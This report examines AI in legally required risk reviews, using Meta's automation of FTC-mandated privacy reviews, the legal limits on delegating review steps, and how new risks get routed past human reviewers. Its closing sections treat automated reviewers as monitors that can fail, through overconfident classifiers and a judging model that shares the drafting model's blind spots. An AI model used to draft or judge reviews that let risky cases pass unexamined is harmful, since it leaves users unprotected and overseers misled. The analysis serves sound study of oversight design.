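# Using AI for legally required risk reviews, and keeping human reviewers meaningful

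## What mandated risk reviews are and how AI came to do them

A mandated risk review examines an activity for possible harm, either beforehand or while it is under way, because a law, a regulation, or a court or agency order requires it. The review is meant to make someone look for harm while the plan can still change, and to leave a record that outsiders can check. Much of the work is repetitive, and some organisations now give parts of it to AI systems. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has done this extensively with reviews required by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law.

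In a privacy review, reviewers examine what an organisation will do with people's data. In 2020 Facebook (now Meta) planned a grant programme for small businesses in Europe. The privacy review limited how the company could use applicants' data, and the programme could not launch until staff had validated the safeguards, according to Facebook's *Sharing Progress on Our Privacy Work* (2020). The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risks of illegal content on their services and the risks their services pose to children, and these assessments must be "suitable and sufficient". In most countries, an ethics committee must weigh a clinical trial's risks to participants before the first patient enrols.

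Some of these duties apply to a whole industry, while others apply to one company because of its past conduct. Meta's duty to the FTC is the second kind. It comes from a consent decree, which is a settlement with a public authority, entered as a binding order, that commits a company to stated duties. The FTC calls its version a consent order.

### The steps of a review, and where AI can enter

The names of the stages vary by law, but most reviews go through the same seven. The table follows an invented case, a proposed photo app feature that would show teenagers which of their friends are nearby.

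| Step | In the invented case | What an AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The product team describes the feature, its users and the data it collects | Fill in the form from design documents and code |
| Sorting | Someone judges how much scrutiny the case needs | Score the case or match it to a category |
| Finding risks | Reviewers ask how a stalker might use the feature | List known risks and search past cases for similar ones |
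| Choosing safeguards | Reviewers ask for approximate locations and an off-by-default setting | Match each risk to a standard requirement |
| Decision | The feature goes ahead, changes or stops | Issue an approval, a refusal or a set of conditions |
| Sign-off | A named person takes responsibility | Assemble the evidence for that person |
| Record | The organisation keeps its reasons and evidence | Write the summary and log later changes |

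When an AI drafts a review, it fills in the form, and a human reviewer reads it and formally makes the decision. This arrangement is weakest when the draft leaves something out. If the form for the photo app doesn't mention that 13-year-olds can switch the feature on, the reviewer may never think to ask about it.

An AI that sorts cases performs triage, dividing them by apparent risk so that they receive different amounts of scrutiny. Typically the system estimates each case's risk and sends any case above a set level, the escalation threshold, to a person. The organisation can also set hard triggers, which are features, such as use by children, that send a case to a person whatever its score. The treatment of cases below the threshold matters most. If a person still reads them, only more quickly, the sorting just allocates time. If the organisation clears them without anyone examining them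 first, which is called auto-approval, the sorting has decided the outcome, even if the organisation doesn't call it a decision.

When an AI decides a case, it issues the approval or refusal itself. A common halfway form is conditional approval, in which the system lists conditions and the product team then confirms that it has met them. In this report, "AI reviewer" means any automated system that sorts or decides cases, whether it runs on fixed rules, a trained classifier or a language model. The term excludes tools that only draft.

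Auto-approval can result in a miss, which is a case the system cleared despite a material risk. Some misses are errors about familiar risks, while others involve a novel risk, meaning a way of causing harm that the review categories, past cases or training data do not cover. The organisation will not find either kind unless it looks for them, usually by drawing an audit sample, a set of auto-approved cases that a person examines in full.

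### Meta's reviews up to 2024

Facebook first reached an agreement with the FTC over personal data in 2012. The agency later found that the company had broken it, and in 2019 the two settled again, with a $5 billion penalty and duties that bind Meta until 2039, according to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*. The company built its current review organisation under that settlement.

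People ran Meta's review process. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, described teams of reviewers who asked whether a new feature could violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. No update could go out to billions of users until the risk assessors had approved it. According to Meta's own *Privacy Progress Update*, which covers 2024, a team of privacy experts from different functions evaluated each project and determined what had to change before launch. If the experts and the product team disagreed, they had to escalate the dispute to product and policy leaders and finally to the chief executive. Meta reviewed an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month this way.

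Reviewers could hold a launch and require that a disagreement go to more senior people. Both powers depended on reviewers being separate from the people who wanted to launch.

The process was already partly automated by then. In the same account, Meta describes a "decision framework" that let it automate and streamline reviews by drawing on earlier reviews of similar projects, and software checks to confirm that engineers had built the safeguards a review required. Those checks are a useful addition to the seven steps, because a required safeguard might otherwise never be built. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product privacy and compliance, wrote in January 2025 that Meta had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019 and that the resulting infrastructure helped it ship products faster (Protti (2025), in *Reflecting on Meta’s $8 Billion Investment in Privacy*).

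### The changes of 2025

In February 2025 the technology news site The Information, citing an internal post, reported that Meta's privacy teams would have less authority to delay launches. Product teams would make the final decision on which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to release. Executives had complained that reviews slowed the company down. According to Social Media Today, Meta replied that it was not relaxing any data controls and that it regularly improved its processes to identify risks better and streamline decisions.

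In March Protti told staff on an internal forum that the company was "empowering product teams". Meta stepped up the roll-out of automation through April and May, according to an employee who spoke to Allyn and Bond. Their report, published on 31 May, drew on internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of all risk assessments. A slide described the new procedure. A product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and, in most cases, then receives an "instant decision" identifying the areas of risk and the requirements that address them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met those requirements.

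Human review was no longer the default, but product teams could still choose it for projects with new risks or when they wanted more feedback. Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and kept human expertise for "novel and complex issues". According to the documents, however, the company was considering automating reviews of AI safety, youth risk and what it calls integrity, which includes violent content and falsehoods. Users in the European Union might see less of a change, because Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would still make decisions about their products and data, according to an internal announcement.

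Protti told staff that the 90% figure covered both the automation of risk reviews and a larger say for product teams. These are separate reforms, and Meta could have given product teams more authority without using AI. The Information's February report was about this transfer of authority, as is the best-known criticism of the plan, from Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022. Krieger told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company does not primarily evaluate them on privacy. Krieger also said that earlier self-assessments of this kind had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Even a very accurate AI reviewer would do little about that if the product team could decide what information the system received and whether a person looked at the result.

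The job cuts followed in October. Protti told the risk organisation in a memo that Meta had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent and automated process and so needed fewer people in some areas. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, cites a Business Insider report of 23 October for the memo. CPO Magazine dates the memo to 29 October, but that is after the Business Insider report. The cuts affected the product risk programme managers, shared services, and the Global Security & Privacy team, which Meta merged with its regulatory readiness staff and the data protection officer's team, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*.

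The figure of more than 100 comes from New York Times reporting, summarised in The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push*; Protti gave no number. Most of those leaving had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. CPO Magazine, describing the same reporting, says instead that at least 100 people either lost their jobs or moved to other ones. According to The Week, AI at that point reviewed low-risk updates and people audited them later, while people still reviewed products with high or novel risk.

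### Meta's later account of the system

Meta's *Privacy progress update* for UK readers, a newer edition of the company's privacy report, says Meta reviews 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, nearly 30% more than before. According to the report, Meta has written hundreds of reusable internal requirements into the review system, such as deleting a user's data within a certain time of a request. Product teams apply these from the start, and software continuously checks that the technical solution works. Where the requirements do not cover a new product, as with certain AI features, senior experts make the critical decisions, which Meta then turns into new requirements.

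That last step lets one careful judgement protect thousands of later projects, but it also turns a careless one into a rule that the system will apply to projects the expert never imagined. The earlier edition described a cross-functional expert team and a route to the chief executive. Meta's risk-review section in this edition mentions neither, though either may still exist.

*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, March 2026) gives the fullest description so far of how Meta uses AI in these reviews. By then Meta had expanded its privacy review into a company-wide "Risk Review" that also covered safety and security, had AI at its core, and handled tens of thousands of reviews a year. The AI pre-fills documents and identifies the requirements that apply. It also scans product proposals and code for problems while engineers are still writing, and suggests fixes. In most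 cases it does "a first pass", while experts check for accuracy, continue to oversee the process, and concentrate on the newest and most consequential problems. Protti writes that the goal is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

Scanning proposals and code is better than relying on a questionnaire alone, because the code can show that an answer is wrong. A review based only on a questionnaire depends on the candour and imagination of whoever filled it in.

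At 1,800 reviews a month, Meta handles roughly 21,600 a year. If it automated the 90% envisaged in the 2025 documents, people would examine about 2,160 of them before launch, or 180 a month. Meta has not confirmed that it reached that share, and experts may well do better work on each case if they have 180 a month instead of 1,800. But for the other 19,440, Meta would be relying on the system to have recognised which cases needed human review.

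### The arguments on each side

Meta's case for using AI rests on consistency and better use of expert time at least as much as on speed. Protti wrote in 2026 that experts often spent hours gathering information and completing standard forms to start a review. Hundreds of data protection laws around the world keep changing, and no reviewer can remember them all. Two human reviewers may also treat the same feature differently on different days, while using a shared set of requirements should make decisions consistent. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook and now runs a consultancy, agreed in part, telling Allyn and Bond that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI because people can only do so much in a given time. Harbath added that such systems need human checks.

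These benefits are plausible, and the administrative savings are hard to dispute, but the claim about quality is weaker. Protti wrote of "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes" in October 2025 and "dramatically better outcomes" in March 2026, but neither statement included an error rate, a comparison with the old process, or a description of how Meta measured the difference.

The critics' argument begins with the old reviewers' job, which was to object. A former executive told NPR that launching more products faster "with less rigorous scrutiny and opposition" creates higher risks, and an employee close to the process said that reviewers supplied "the human perspective of how things can go wrong". Another former employee doubted that the change served even Meta's interests, since outside scrutiny of each new product regularly finds problems the company should have taken more seriously.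 Krieger was more moderate, saying that automation could streamline the reviews but would make both the reviews and their outcomes worse if pushed too far.

Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) go further in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group. They argue that AI is a tool for replicating patterns and therefore cannot identify new or unintended risks, which is a main purpose of a review. They add that if Meta trains a system on its own record, the system will learn the approval standard that let harmful products through. The general claim is too strong, because a language model can raise a danger that no earlier review listed if someone asks it to look for one. The worry about inherited standards is much better supported, because Meta has said that it automated reviews by drawing on past ones.

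Their essay also contains the best evidence against treating the human process as a safe baseline. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, along with its chief ethicist, had approved an internal document that allowed the company's chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. The Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a British charity that works on suicide prevention among young people, later asked the UK regulator Ofcom to consider investigating Meta's risk assessments. It argued that an adequate assessment would have captured the chatbot risks to teenagers that the company was by then rushing to address. These episodes show that human reviewers, even senior ones, won't necessarily stop a harmful decision, but they don't show whether an AI reviewer would have done better.

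### The June 2025 denial and what outsiders cannot establish

On 6 June 2025, a week after the NPR report, the Molly Rose Foundation and other groups and experts wrote to Ofcom. In their letter, *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (2025), they asked the regulator to state that risk assessments produced wholly or mainly through automation would not normally meet the legal standard. They also suggested that such a large change to a company's review process might itself require a new risk assessment. The letter slightly overstated the news by presenting automation in child safety and AI safety as settled, when NPR had reported that Meta was considering it.

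Three days later Meta denied using AI to make decisions about risk, the regulatory news service MLex reported (Figueiredo, 2025, *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions after UK groups raise concern*). Ofcom said it was reviewing the letter. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote on LinkedIn that month that an automated tool flags the legal and policy requirements that apply to a product. CPO Magazine paraphrased him as saying that the tool takes no part in decisions about risk and mainly saves experts time. The day after the denial, the privacy professionals' association IAPP published a conversation with Sherman titled *Meta's risk evolution: Automating privacy reviews for integrated digital governance*.

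The denial sits awkwardly with what Meta had told NPR less than two weeks earlier. The company had then said that it was automating low-risk decisions, and that it audited the decisions its automated systems made on projects that no person had assessed. There are at least three ways to reconcile the statements:

- The software might have applied fixed rules that Meta did not count as AI. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* notes that the quoted parts of the October memo speak of automation and never of artificial intelligence. NPR, though, described the instant decision as AI-driven.
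- Meta might have regarded the product team as the decision-maker, with the tool merely listing requirements for the team to meet.
- Meta might have reserved the phrase "decisions about risk" for hard cases, so that classing a project as low-risk did not count as one.

Any of the three could make the denial literally true, but none of them puts an independent reviewer in front of a low-risk project before it launches, and the critics were complaining about that lack of review. Because "decision" can mean several things, someone judging another organisation's process would learn more by asking which cases go ahead without a person outside the product team having examined them.

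Protti's March 2026 description does not make clear whether the experts "double checking for accuracy" read every case before launch or a sample of cases afterwards. The division of labour reported in October 2025 suggests later audits for low-risk updates, but Meta has not said how many cases it audits, how it chooses them, or what the audits have found. It has also not said publicly where the escalation threshold lies, who can move it, or whether youth risk and AI safety reviews were automated.

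The missing numbers matter because a company can describe the same performance in very different ways. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 cases carry a material risk. The system sends 100 cases to human reviewers, including 15 of the 20 risky ones, and auto-approves the other 900. Its sensitivity, the share of risky cases that reach a person, is 75%. Its miss rate, the share of auto-approved cases that are risky, is 5 in 900, or about 0.6%. The company could truthfully advertise the low miss rate even though the system approved a quarter of the risky cases without human review. Meta's published accounts of its system contain neither figure.

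Under the FTC settlement, some people see more than the public does. An independent assessor examines the privacy programme, and a committee of Meta's board receives briefings on the results. After Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its chatbots to target advertising, a coalition urged the FTC to require the company to disclose its risk assessments, according to EPIC. Supervision of the settlement is also in dispute. By November 2026, a lawyer for Meta was arguing before a federal judge in Washington that the court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over it, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

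## Working out which parts of a review the law lets a machine do

Whether an organisation may give part of a review to an AI depends first on the wording of its legal duty. Few of these duties mention automated reviewers, so the answer usually depends on whom the duty names and what that person must sign.

### What the FTC order requires

Meta's duty comes from the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order*, issued on 27 April 2020. It lasts at least 20 years from that date, so until at least 2040, not 2039 as CPO Magazine reported. Part VII requires Meta to run a privacy programme. Part VII.E.2, which governs reviews, applies to any new or modified product, service or practice in which Meta collects, uses or shares information from or about an individual consumer.

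Under clause (a), Meta must conduct a privacy review before implementing each of these. The review must assess the risks to the information's privacy, confidentiality and integrity, the safeguards against those risks, and whether users get sufficient notice and, if necessary, give consent. Meta must then document what it launched, the safeguards, and the resulting "decision or recommendation", such as approval, conditional approval or rejection.

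In the order, "integrity" means protecting data from unauthorised destruction, corruption or falsification. Meta's "integrity" reviews deal with harmful content, so the order covers only some of the reviews that the company considered automating in 2025.

Clause (b) adds a written report, the Privacy Review Statement, wherever there is a material risk. The order gives these examples:

- a completely new product, service or practice that has never had a privacy review
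- a material change in what Meta shares with a company it owns
- a modification that materially changes how Meta collects, uses or shares information
- anything directed to minors
- anything involving health, financial, biometric or similarly sensitive information

The Statement describes the information and what Meta will do with it, the notice and consent, the risks, and the safeguards that exist or are still needed. It must also list any other known safeguards that Meta did not adopt, with the reason for each.

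Clause (c) assigns a task to named people, the designated compliance officers, who are the employees responsible for the privacy programme. They must send the chief executive and the independent assessor a quarterly report containing a summary of the quarter's Statements, the Statements themselves, and a list of every privacy decision. Under clause (d), the assessor must receive the Statements and the list at least 21 days before the board's privacy committee meets. Clause (e) entitles the FTC to a copy on request. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), the court settlement behind the order, gives the Justice Department the same right.

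These clauses contain their own triage rule, which only determines how much Meta must write about each case. Every case gets a review and a recorded decision, and cases with a material risk also get a Statement. The examples in clause (b) always require a Statement, so a product directed to minors needs one however low its risk score is.

A company that auto-approves a low-risk feature under this order therefore has to show that the automated process was a privacy review that assessed the feature's risks, safeguards and notice. Meta's account makes this harder to show, because Rob Sherman described a tool that only flags requirements. If that description is right, the assessment must have happened elsewhere, presumably within the product team when no outside reviewer examined the project.

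The material-risk classification also determines what senior people see. Each quarter the chief executive must certify that the programme complies, relying only on personal knowledge, sub-certifications from staff, the summary of Statements and reports of data incidents. A feature that the system wrongly classes as low-risk gets no Statement, so it is missing from the summary. It appears only as one line in the list of decisions, which would run to about 5,400 lines a quarter at Meta's reported 1,800 reviews a month. The assessor could sample that list in 21 days but could hardly examine the file behind every line.

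### Whether the order implies a human reviewer

Part VII.E.2 does not require a person to conduct the review. It places the duty on "Respondent", meaning the company, and the compliance officers' task in this part is to deliver the report. Other parts of the order might still require a human reviewer.

Two passages show that the drafters thought about automation, but they are weak evidence of whether privacy reviews can be automated. Part V.C requires regular automated scans for passwords stored in readable form, and Part VII.E.1.c lists "manual reviews and automated scans" among the ways to monitor outside app developers. This suggests that the FTC would have asked for manual privacy reviews if it had wanted them. But the drafters also mentioned automation where they wanted it and left it out of the privacy review requirements, which may mean they didn't want it there.

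Part VII.J is better evidence for automation. It requires Meta to adjust its programme in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods" of controlling risk. The order classes the privacy review as one of the safeguards that control risk, so Meta has to take better review technology into account.

On the other hand, "assess" and "sufficiency" call for judgement, and in 2020 both parties would have expected people to supply it. This argument is stronger against a questionnaire that matches answers to a fixed list of requirements, which does not obviously assess anything. A language model that examines the design of a particular feature and reports how it could expose someone comes much closer to assessing, even though the technology is newer.

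Part VII.C requires "a qualified employee or employees" to be responsible for the programme, and only a majority of the board's privacy committee can remove them. A person must therefore be in charge of the programme, but not necessarily of each review.

The certifications in Part XI are the best argument for human involvement. The chief executive relies on sub-certifications, which must come from "knowledgeable personnel charged with implementing the Privacy Program". Staff would have little knowledge to certify if they neither examined cases nor tested the system that examines them. Regularly testing the system might give them enough, so the certifications seem to require people who understand how well the reviews work, without requiring them to read every review.

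Part VII.F of the order also requires Meta to test the effectiveness of its safeguards, including the review process, at least once a year. If Meta revises a safeguard partway through an assessment period, the assessor must evaluate the new version separately. Moving from human reviewers to an AI would be such a revision. The assessor also may not base any finding primarily on management's assertions.

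The better reading is that an AI may conduct individual reviews, provided that it really assesses each case and that people test it well enough to certify the programme honestly. A court that kept closely to the text would probably accept this reading, but one that gave weight to what the parties understood by a review in 2019 might not. It is also unsettled who would decide. The FTC's stipulated order reserves the court's jurisdiction over its "construction, modification, and enforcement", and Meta has argued that only the court, not the FTC, has authority over the settlement.

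### Four other duties

The UK duty is in section 9 of the Online Safety Act, in the part on providers of regulated user-to-user and search services. Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2026) gives guidance on it. Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to very large online platforms and search engines. Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires data protection impact assessments. The newest rules come from California's privacy agency, the CPPA (2026).

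| Duty | What triggers it | Who must take part or sign | What goes on record | Rule on automating the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act, section 9 | Running a service where users can encounter each other's content, and again before any significant change to its design or operation | Section 9 names only the provider; Ofcom's guidance expects a named responsible person | A risk level, with evidence, for each of 18 kinds of illegal content; who completed and who approved the assessment | None in section 9 |
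| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Being a very large platform or search engine: every year, and before launching functions likely to have a critical impact on the risks | Article 34(1) names only the provider | A report on the systemic risks, specific to the service | None in Article 34(1) |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Planning to process personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms | The organisation in control of the data, with advice from its data protection officer if it has one, and the views of affected people where appropriate | The processing and its purpose, why it is necessary and proportionate, the risks, and the measures against them | None |
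| California's risk assessment rules | Six listed activities, including selling personal information and processing sensitive information | Staff who take part in the processing; a person with a say in whether it goes ahead; an executive who attests | A specific purpose, the data, benefits, harms and safeguards, and the names of contributors and approvers | None, but the rules mention "the individuals conducting the risk assessment" |

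The UK phrase "suitable and sufficient" sets a standard of quality that applies whoever does the work. Ofcom says an assessment must be specific to the service, reflect its risks accurately, and consider both intended and unintended uses. Large services should go beyond complaints and user data to sources such as product tests, independent experts and consultation with users. An AI can summarise that evidence, but a provider that used a model in place of the experts and users would have less evidence. The record must also state who completed the assessment, which implies that a person completes it but doesn't forbid that person to use software.

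Changing the review process can itself trigger the UK duty. Ofcom's examples of changes likely to be significant include a change in staff numbers that affects a provider's resources for assessing and mitigating risk. This supports the Molly Rose Foundation's suggestion that automating reviews might require a new risk assessment. The current guidance dates from June 2026, after Meta's job cuts, but a large platform planning similar cuts now would have to consider whether they trigger the duty.

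Under the Digital Services Act, a provider must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" its systemic risks. A provider that could not explain how its system reached a result would struggle to show that it had been diligent. The Act also protects the head of the compliance function, who reports directly to the company's management body, may warn it about these risks, and cannot be removed without its approval, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The European Commission says providers must send their reports, including those on new functions, to the national regulator and the Commission without undue delay.

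The GDPR duty may soon become easier to automate. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a pending reform called the Digital Omnibus would have the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, list the processing that does and does not need an impact assessment. The Board would also draw up a common template and method. Its lists would replace the differing national ones, according to the legal news site Lexgo. Software could then close some cases by applying a legal exemption, without estimating their risk. Governments were still negotiating the reform in May 2026, when the presidency circulated a revised compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

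California comes closest to reserving a step for a human. Someone with authority to help decide whether the processing goes ahead must review and approve the assessment, and the report must give that person's name and position. A member of the executive team then attests, under penalty of perjury, that the business has done its assessments and that the information it submits about them is true. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that few people can do this, since executive teams typically have a dozen members or fewer. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and the first submissions are due on 1 April 2028, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

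The texts also differ on whether an earlier review can cover a new feature, which matters for any system that matches new features to past decisions. California allows one assessment for a set of similar activities that present similar risks, and the GDPR has a comparable rule. Under both, a correct match can make a new assessment unnecessary. The FTC order requires a review of "each" new or modified product, so a match can inform the new review but cannot replace it.

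### Sorting a duty's verbs

A compliance team can divide the work between people and AI by copying out each verb that states a legal duty in texts like these, along with who must act, on what, and by when. The team then sorts the tasks into three groups. A task is delegable if an AI can do it under ordinary quality control. It is delegable with a check if a person must examine each output, or enough of them to know how often they are wrong. It is reserved if only a person can validly do it, though an AI may prepare the papers.

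Four questions settle most cases:

1. Does the law name an individual or an office? If so, reserve the task. If it names only the company, go on to the next question.
2. Does the act consist of taking responsibility, as certifying and attesting do? If so, reserve it.
3. Is the output a fact that someone could look up, or a judgement? Facts are delegable, while judgements need a check.
4. Will someone later sign a statement that depends on this step? If so, strengthen the check until that person could sign honestly.

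| Task | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the data a product uses (FTC order, California) | Delegable | Anyone can compare the description with the code |
| Document a decision (FTC order) | Delegable | The decision already exists |
| Assess the risks (all five duties) | Delegable with a check | It is a judgement, and no text names who must make it |
| Give reasons for rejecting a safeguard (FTC order) | Delegable with a check | Only the person who rejected it can confirm the reason |
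| Approve a product (FTC order) | Delegable with a check | Approval is a possible outcome, but the order names no approver |
| Approve an assessment (California) | Reserved | The rules require an individual with authority over the launch |
| Advise on an assessment (GDPR) | Reserved | The advice must come from the data protection officer |
| Deliver the quarterly report (FTC order) | Reserved | The duty belongs to the compliance officers |
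| Certify or attest (FTC order, California) | Reserved | The signer vouches for what they know |

"Approve" appears in two different groups, so a company cannot sort the verbs once and apply the result everywhere. The sorting also covers only what the law permits. The law may let an AI do an assessment that it does badly, and a person who signs without reading adds little, even if the statute requires the signature.

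When the law's wording leaves real doubt about whether a person is required, adding one is safer. An unnecessary human check takes some hours of work, but if a regulator later decides that the automated process never counted as a review, every product that went through it may have launched unlawfully.

### A message-suggestion feature for teenagers

To see how the FTC order would apply, suppose Meta builds a feature for users aged 13 to 17 that reads a conversation and suggests replies.

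1. **Deciding whether the order applies.** The product team might report that it collects no data, because the phone generates the suggestions itself. The order covers using information as well as collecting it, so the feature probably falls within it anyway. An AI can handle this step if the intake form asks about use.

2. **Checking for material risk.** The feature is directed to minors, so it needs a Statement, and a fixed rule is enough to establish that. If Meta had offered it to users of all ages, the answer would be less clear, because the order doesn't define "directed to minors". A prudent company would set the trigger to cover anything teenagers can use. Private messages may also contain health details, which are another of the order's examples.

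3. **Assessing the risks.** An AI could read the design documents and code and point out that a suggested reply might reveal a user's school, or carry a detail from one chat into another. A privacy specialist then checks the list for gaps. The specialist might add that an adult posing as a teenager could ask personal questions and let the feature draft the answers. The review must also consider notice. The order's definition of a clear disclosure judges it by reasonable members of the audience, such as children. Clause (a) does not use that defined term, but it is a sensible standard for a feature aimed at 13-year-olds.

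4. **Making the decision.** The likely result is conditional approval, with the feature off by default and no suggestions that mention a school or location. The order names no approver. Since the case has already hit a hard trigger, though, checking a sample of similar cases later would be too weak. A person from outside the product team should read this one before launch.

5. **Writing the Statement.** An AI can draft most of it, including the data types and the wording of the notice. The rejected safeguards need more care. Suppose the team considered limiting suggestions to a fixed set of harmless phrases and decided against it. A model asked for the reason might write that fixed phrases would be less useful, when in fact the team was trying to meet a deadline. The person who made the choice has to supply the reason or confirm it. Clause (b) also sets no deadline of its own, so Meta could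 arguably write the Statement after launch, but by then the list of rejected safeguards could no longer influence the design.

6. **Reporting and certifying.** Software can assemble the quarterly report. A compliance officer must deliver it, with a detailed discussion of the risks to teenagers and how Meta addressed them. The chief executive and the compliance officers then certify the programme within 45 days of the end of the quarter.

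7. **Handling later changes.** If the team later lets the feature read photos as well, that is a modified product, and Meta must review it again before release. An AI that monitors code changes would be useful here, because the team may think of the change as a small improvement and never submit it.

The same feature would probably need other reviews too. In the UK, Ofcom treats new functions and changes that materially affect children as likely to be significant, so Meta would have to reassess the risks of illegal content, including grooming, before launch. In California, the CPPA counts children's names and birthdays as sensitive information in its example of a toy shop, so the feature would probably need an assessment there, at least for younger teenagers. A person with a say in the launch would have to approve that assessment. The FTC order does not require this approval, but if Meta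 wanted a single process for all three reviews, it would have to include it from the start.

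## How new kinds of risk end up on the low-risk path, and how to stop it

A process can follow the law's wording closely and still auto-approve the wrong cases. An AI reviewer works from a file, so it can send a case to a person only if something in that file looks risky or unusual. If a misleading file looks ordinary, the AI approves the case and nobody reads the file to discover the problem. A better model fixes only part of this, because the file is often already misleading when the model receives it.

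### Six routes to a wrong classification

Sometimes the form has no question about the hazard. In 2017 the fitness app Strava published a world map of its users' combined exercise routes, without names. Early the next year people noticed that the map traced the outlines of military bases, in places where hardly anyone except soldiers used the app. If a privacy form had asked whether the map named any individual, the truthful answer would have been no.

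The team that wants to launch a feature usually writes its description. Suppose the form asks whether the feature affects children. A team changing how an app ranks videos may answer no because it did not design the change for children, although many of the viewers are 14. The team had a reason to prefer that reading, even though it did not lie. Allyn and Bond reported that Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch, and those teams choose whether to request a manual review.

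A large change can also arrive in pieces. A messaging app starts storing users' approximate location in January to show them the weather. In March it begins suggesting friends of friends, and in May it combines the two in a "people nearby" tab. Each step is a small change to something already approved, so no one reviews the finished product, even though it would help a stalker. A team might split a project to avoid review, but engineers who release software in small steps will avoid it without meaning to.

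Other new practices closely resemble approved ones but differ in a way that changes the risk. Meta has personalised advertising for years using what people click and like. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would also use what people tell its chatbots. The two practices would look nearly identical on most forms because the users, purpose and advertising system are the same, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses and relationships. In Center for Digital Democracy's *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), 36 organisations argued that this was plainly a "new or modified" practice that needed its own assessment under the FTC order. Meta has not published its review, so outsiders can't tell how it classed the change. A system that learns from past cases is especially prone to missing such a difference. If the source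 of the data never affected an earlier decision, the system will have learned to give it almost no weight.

A trained classifier can be very confident about something unlike any of its training data. A simple classifier adds up weighted features into a score, *z*, and converts it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a score of 5 in favour of "low risk" becomes 99.3%. Nothing in the formula measures whether the training data contained a similar case. Suppose a company trained its classifier on photo and messaging features and now wants to sell a headset that infers mood from brain signals. According to the file, the feature is optional, stores data on the device and shares nothing. The classifier counts all of that towards "low risk" and gives "brain signals" no weight, because no earlier file mentioned them. Sending only the uncertain cases to people would therefore not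 catch the headset. Neural networks can have the same problem. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that a widely used family of them becomes almost certain of its answers far from the training data, in nearly every direction. A language model might well recognise that brain signals are sensitive, but if the company asks it only to choose a category, any doubt may not appear in the answer.

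Last, a new kind of risk can end up on the low-risk path when one model fills in the form and a similar model judges it. Say the drafting model describes a tool that transcribes voice notes but leaves out that it will also record bystanders. If the judging model misses the same risk, it will find the form complete. Suppose each model overlooks a given kind of risk 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would overlook it in 1% of cases. If the second model overlooks half of what the first one overlooked, both overlook it in 5% of cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Meta has not said whether the model that pre-fills its documents also does the first pass of the review.

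### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case of misrouting did not involve an AI reviewer, and no one has reported that the other cases below did. These cases show what a misleading file looks like, and the same files would probably have misled software too, but they can't show how often an AI would make these mistakes.

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a failed sensor set off flight-control software called MCAS, which tilts the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but US law allows it to delegate much of that work to the manufacturer's employees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examines what went wrong with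 the certification.

Boeing filed the 737 MAX as a modification of an existing aircraft. The rules for modifications require a new assessment only of the parts that change or are affected by a change. Boeing presented each change separately, and many of its documents were revised versions of those for the previous 737, so the description of the MCAS software was scattered among several of them. Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds, which made it much more aggressive, but the certification plans and some of the safety documents were never updated to match.

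Boeing also avoided calling MCAS new. In a 2013 email, Boeing staff warned that stressing that the software was new could mean more demanding certification and more pilot training, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed "culture of concealment" in 737 MAX design, report says*, which quotes a congressional investigation. The company described MCAS as an addition to its existing Speed Trim system. A Boeing employee acting on the FAA's behalf agreed with this approach, according to a passage from the same investigation quoted by AirInsight. Requiring simulator training for pilots could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on its Southwest Airlines contract alone, according to CBS News.

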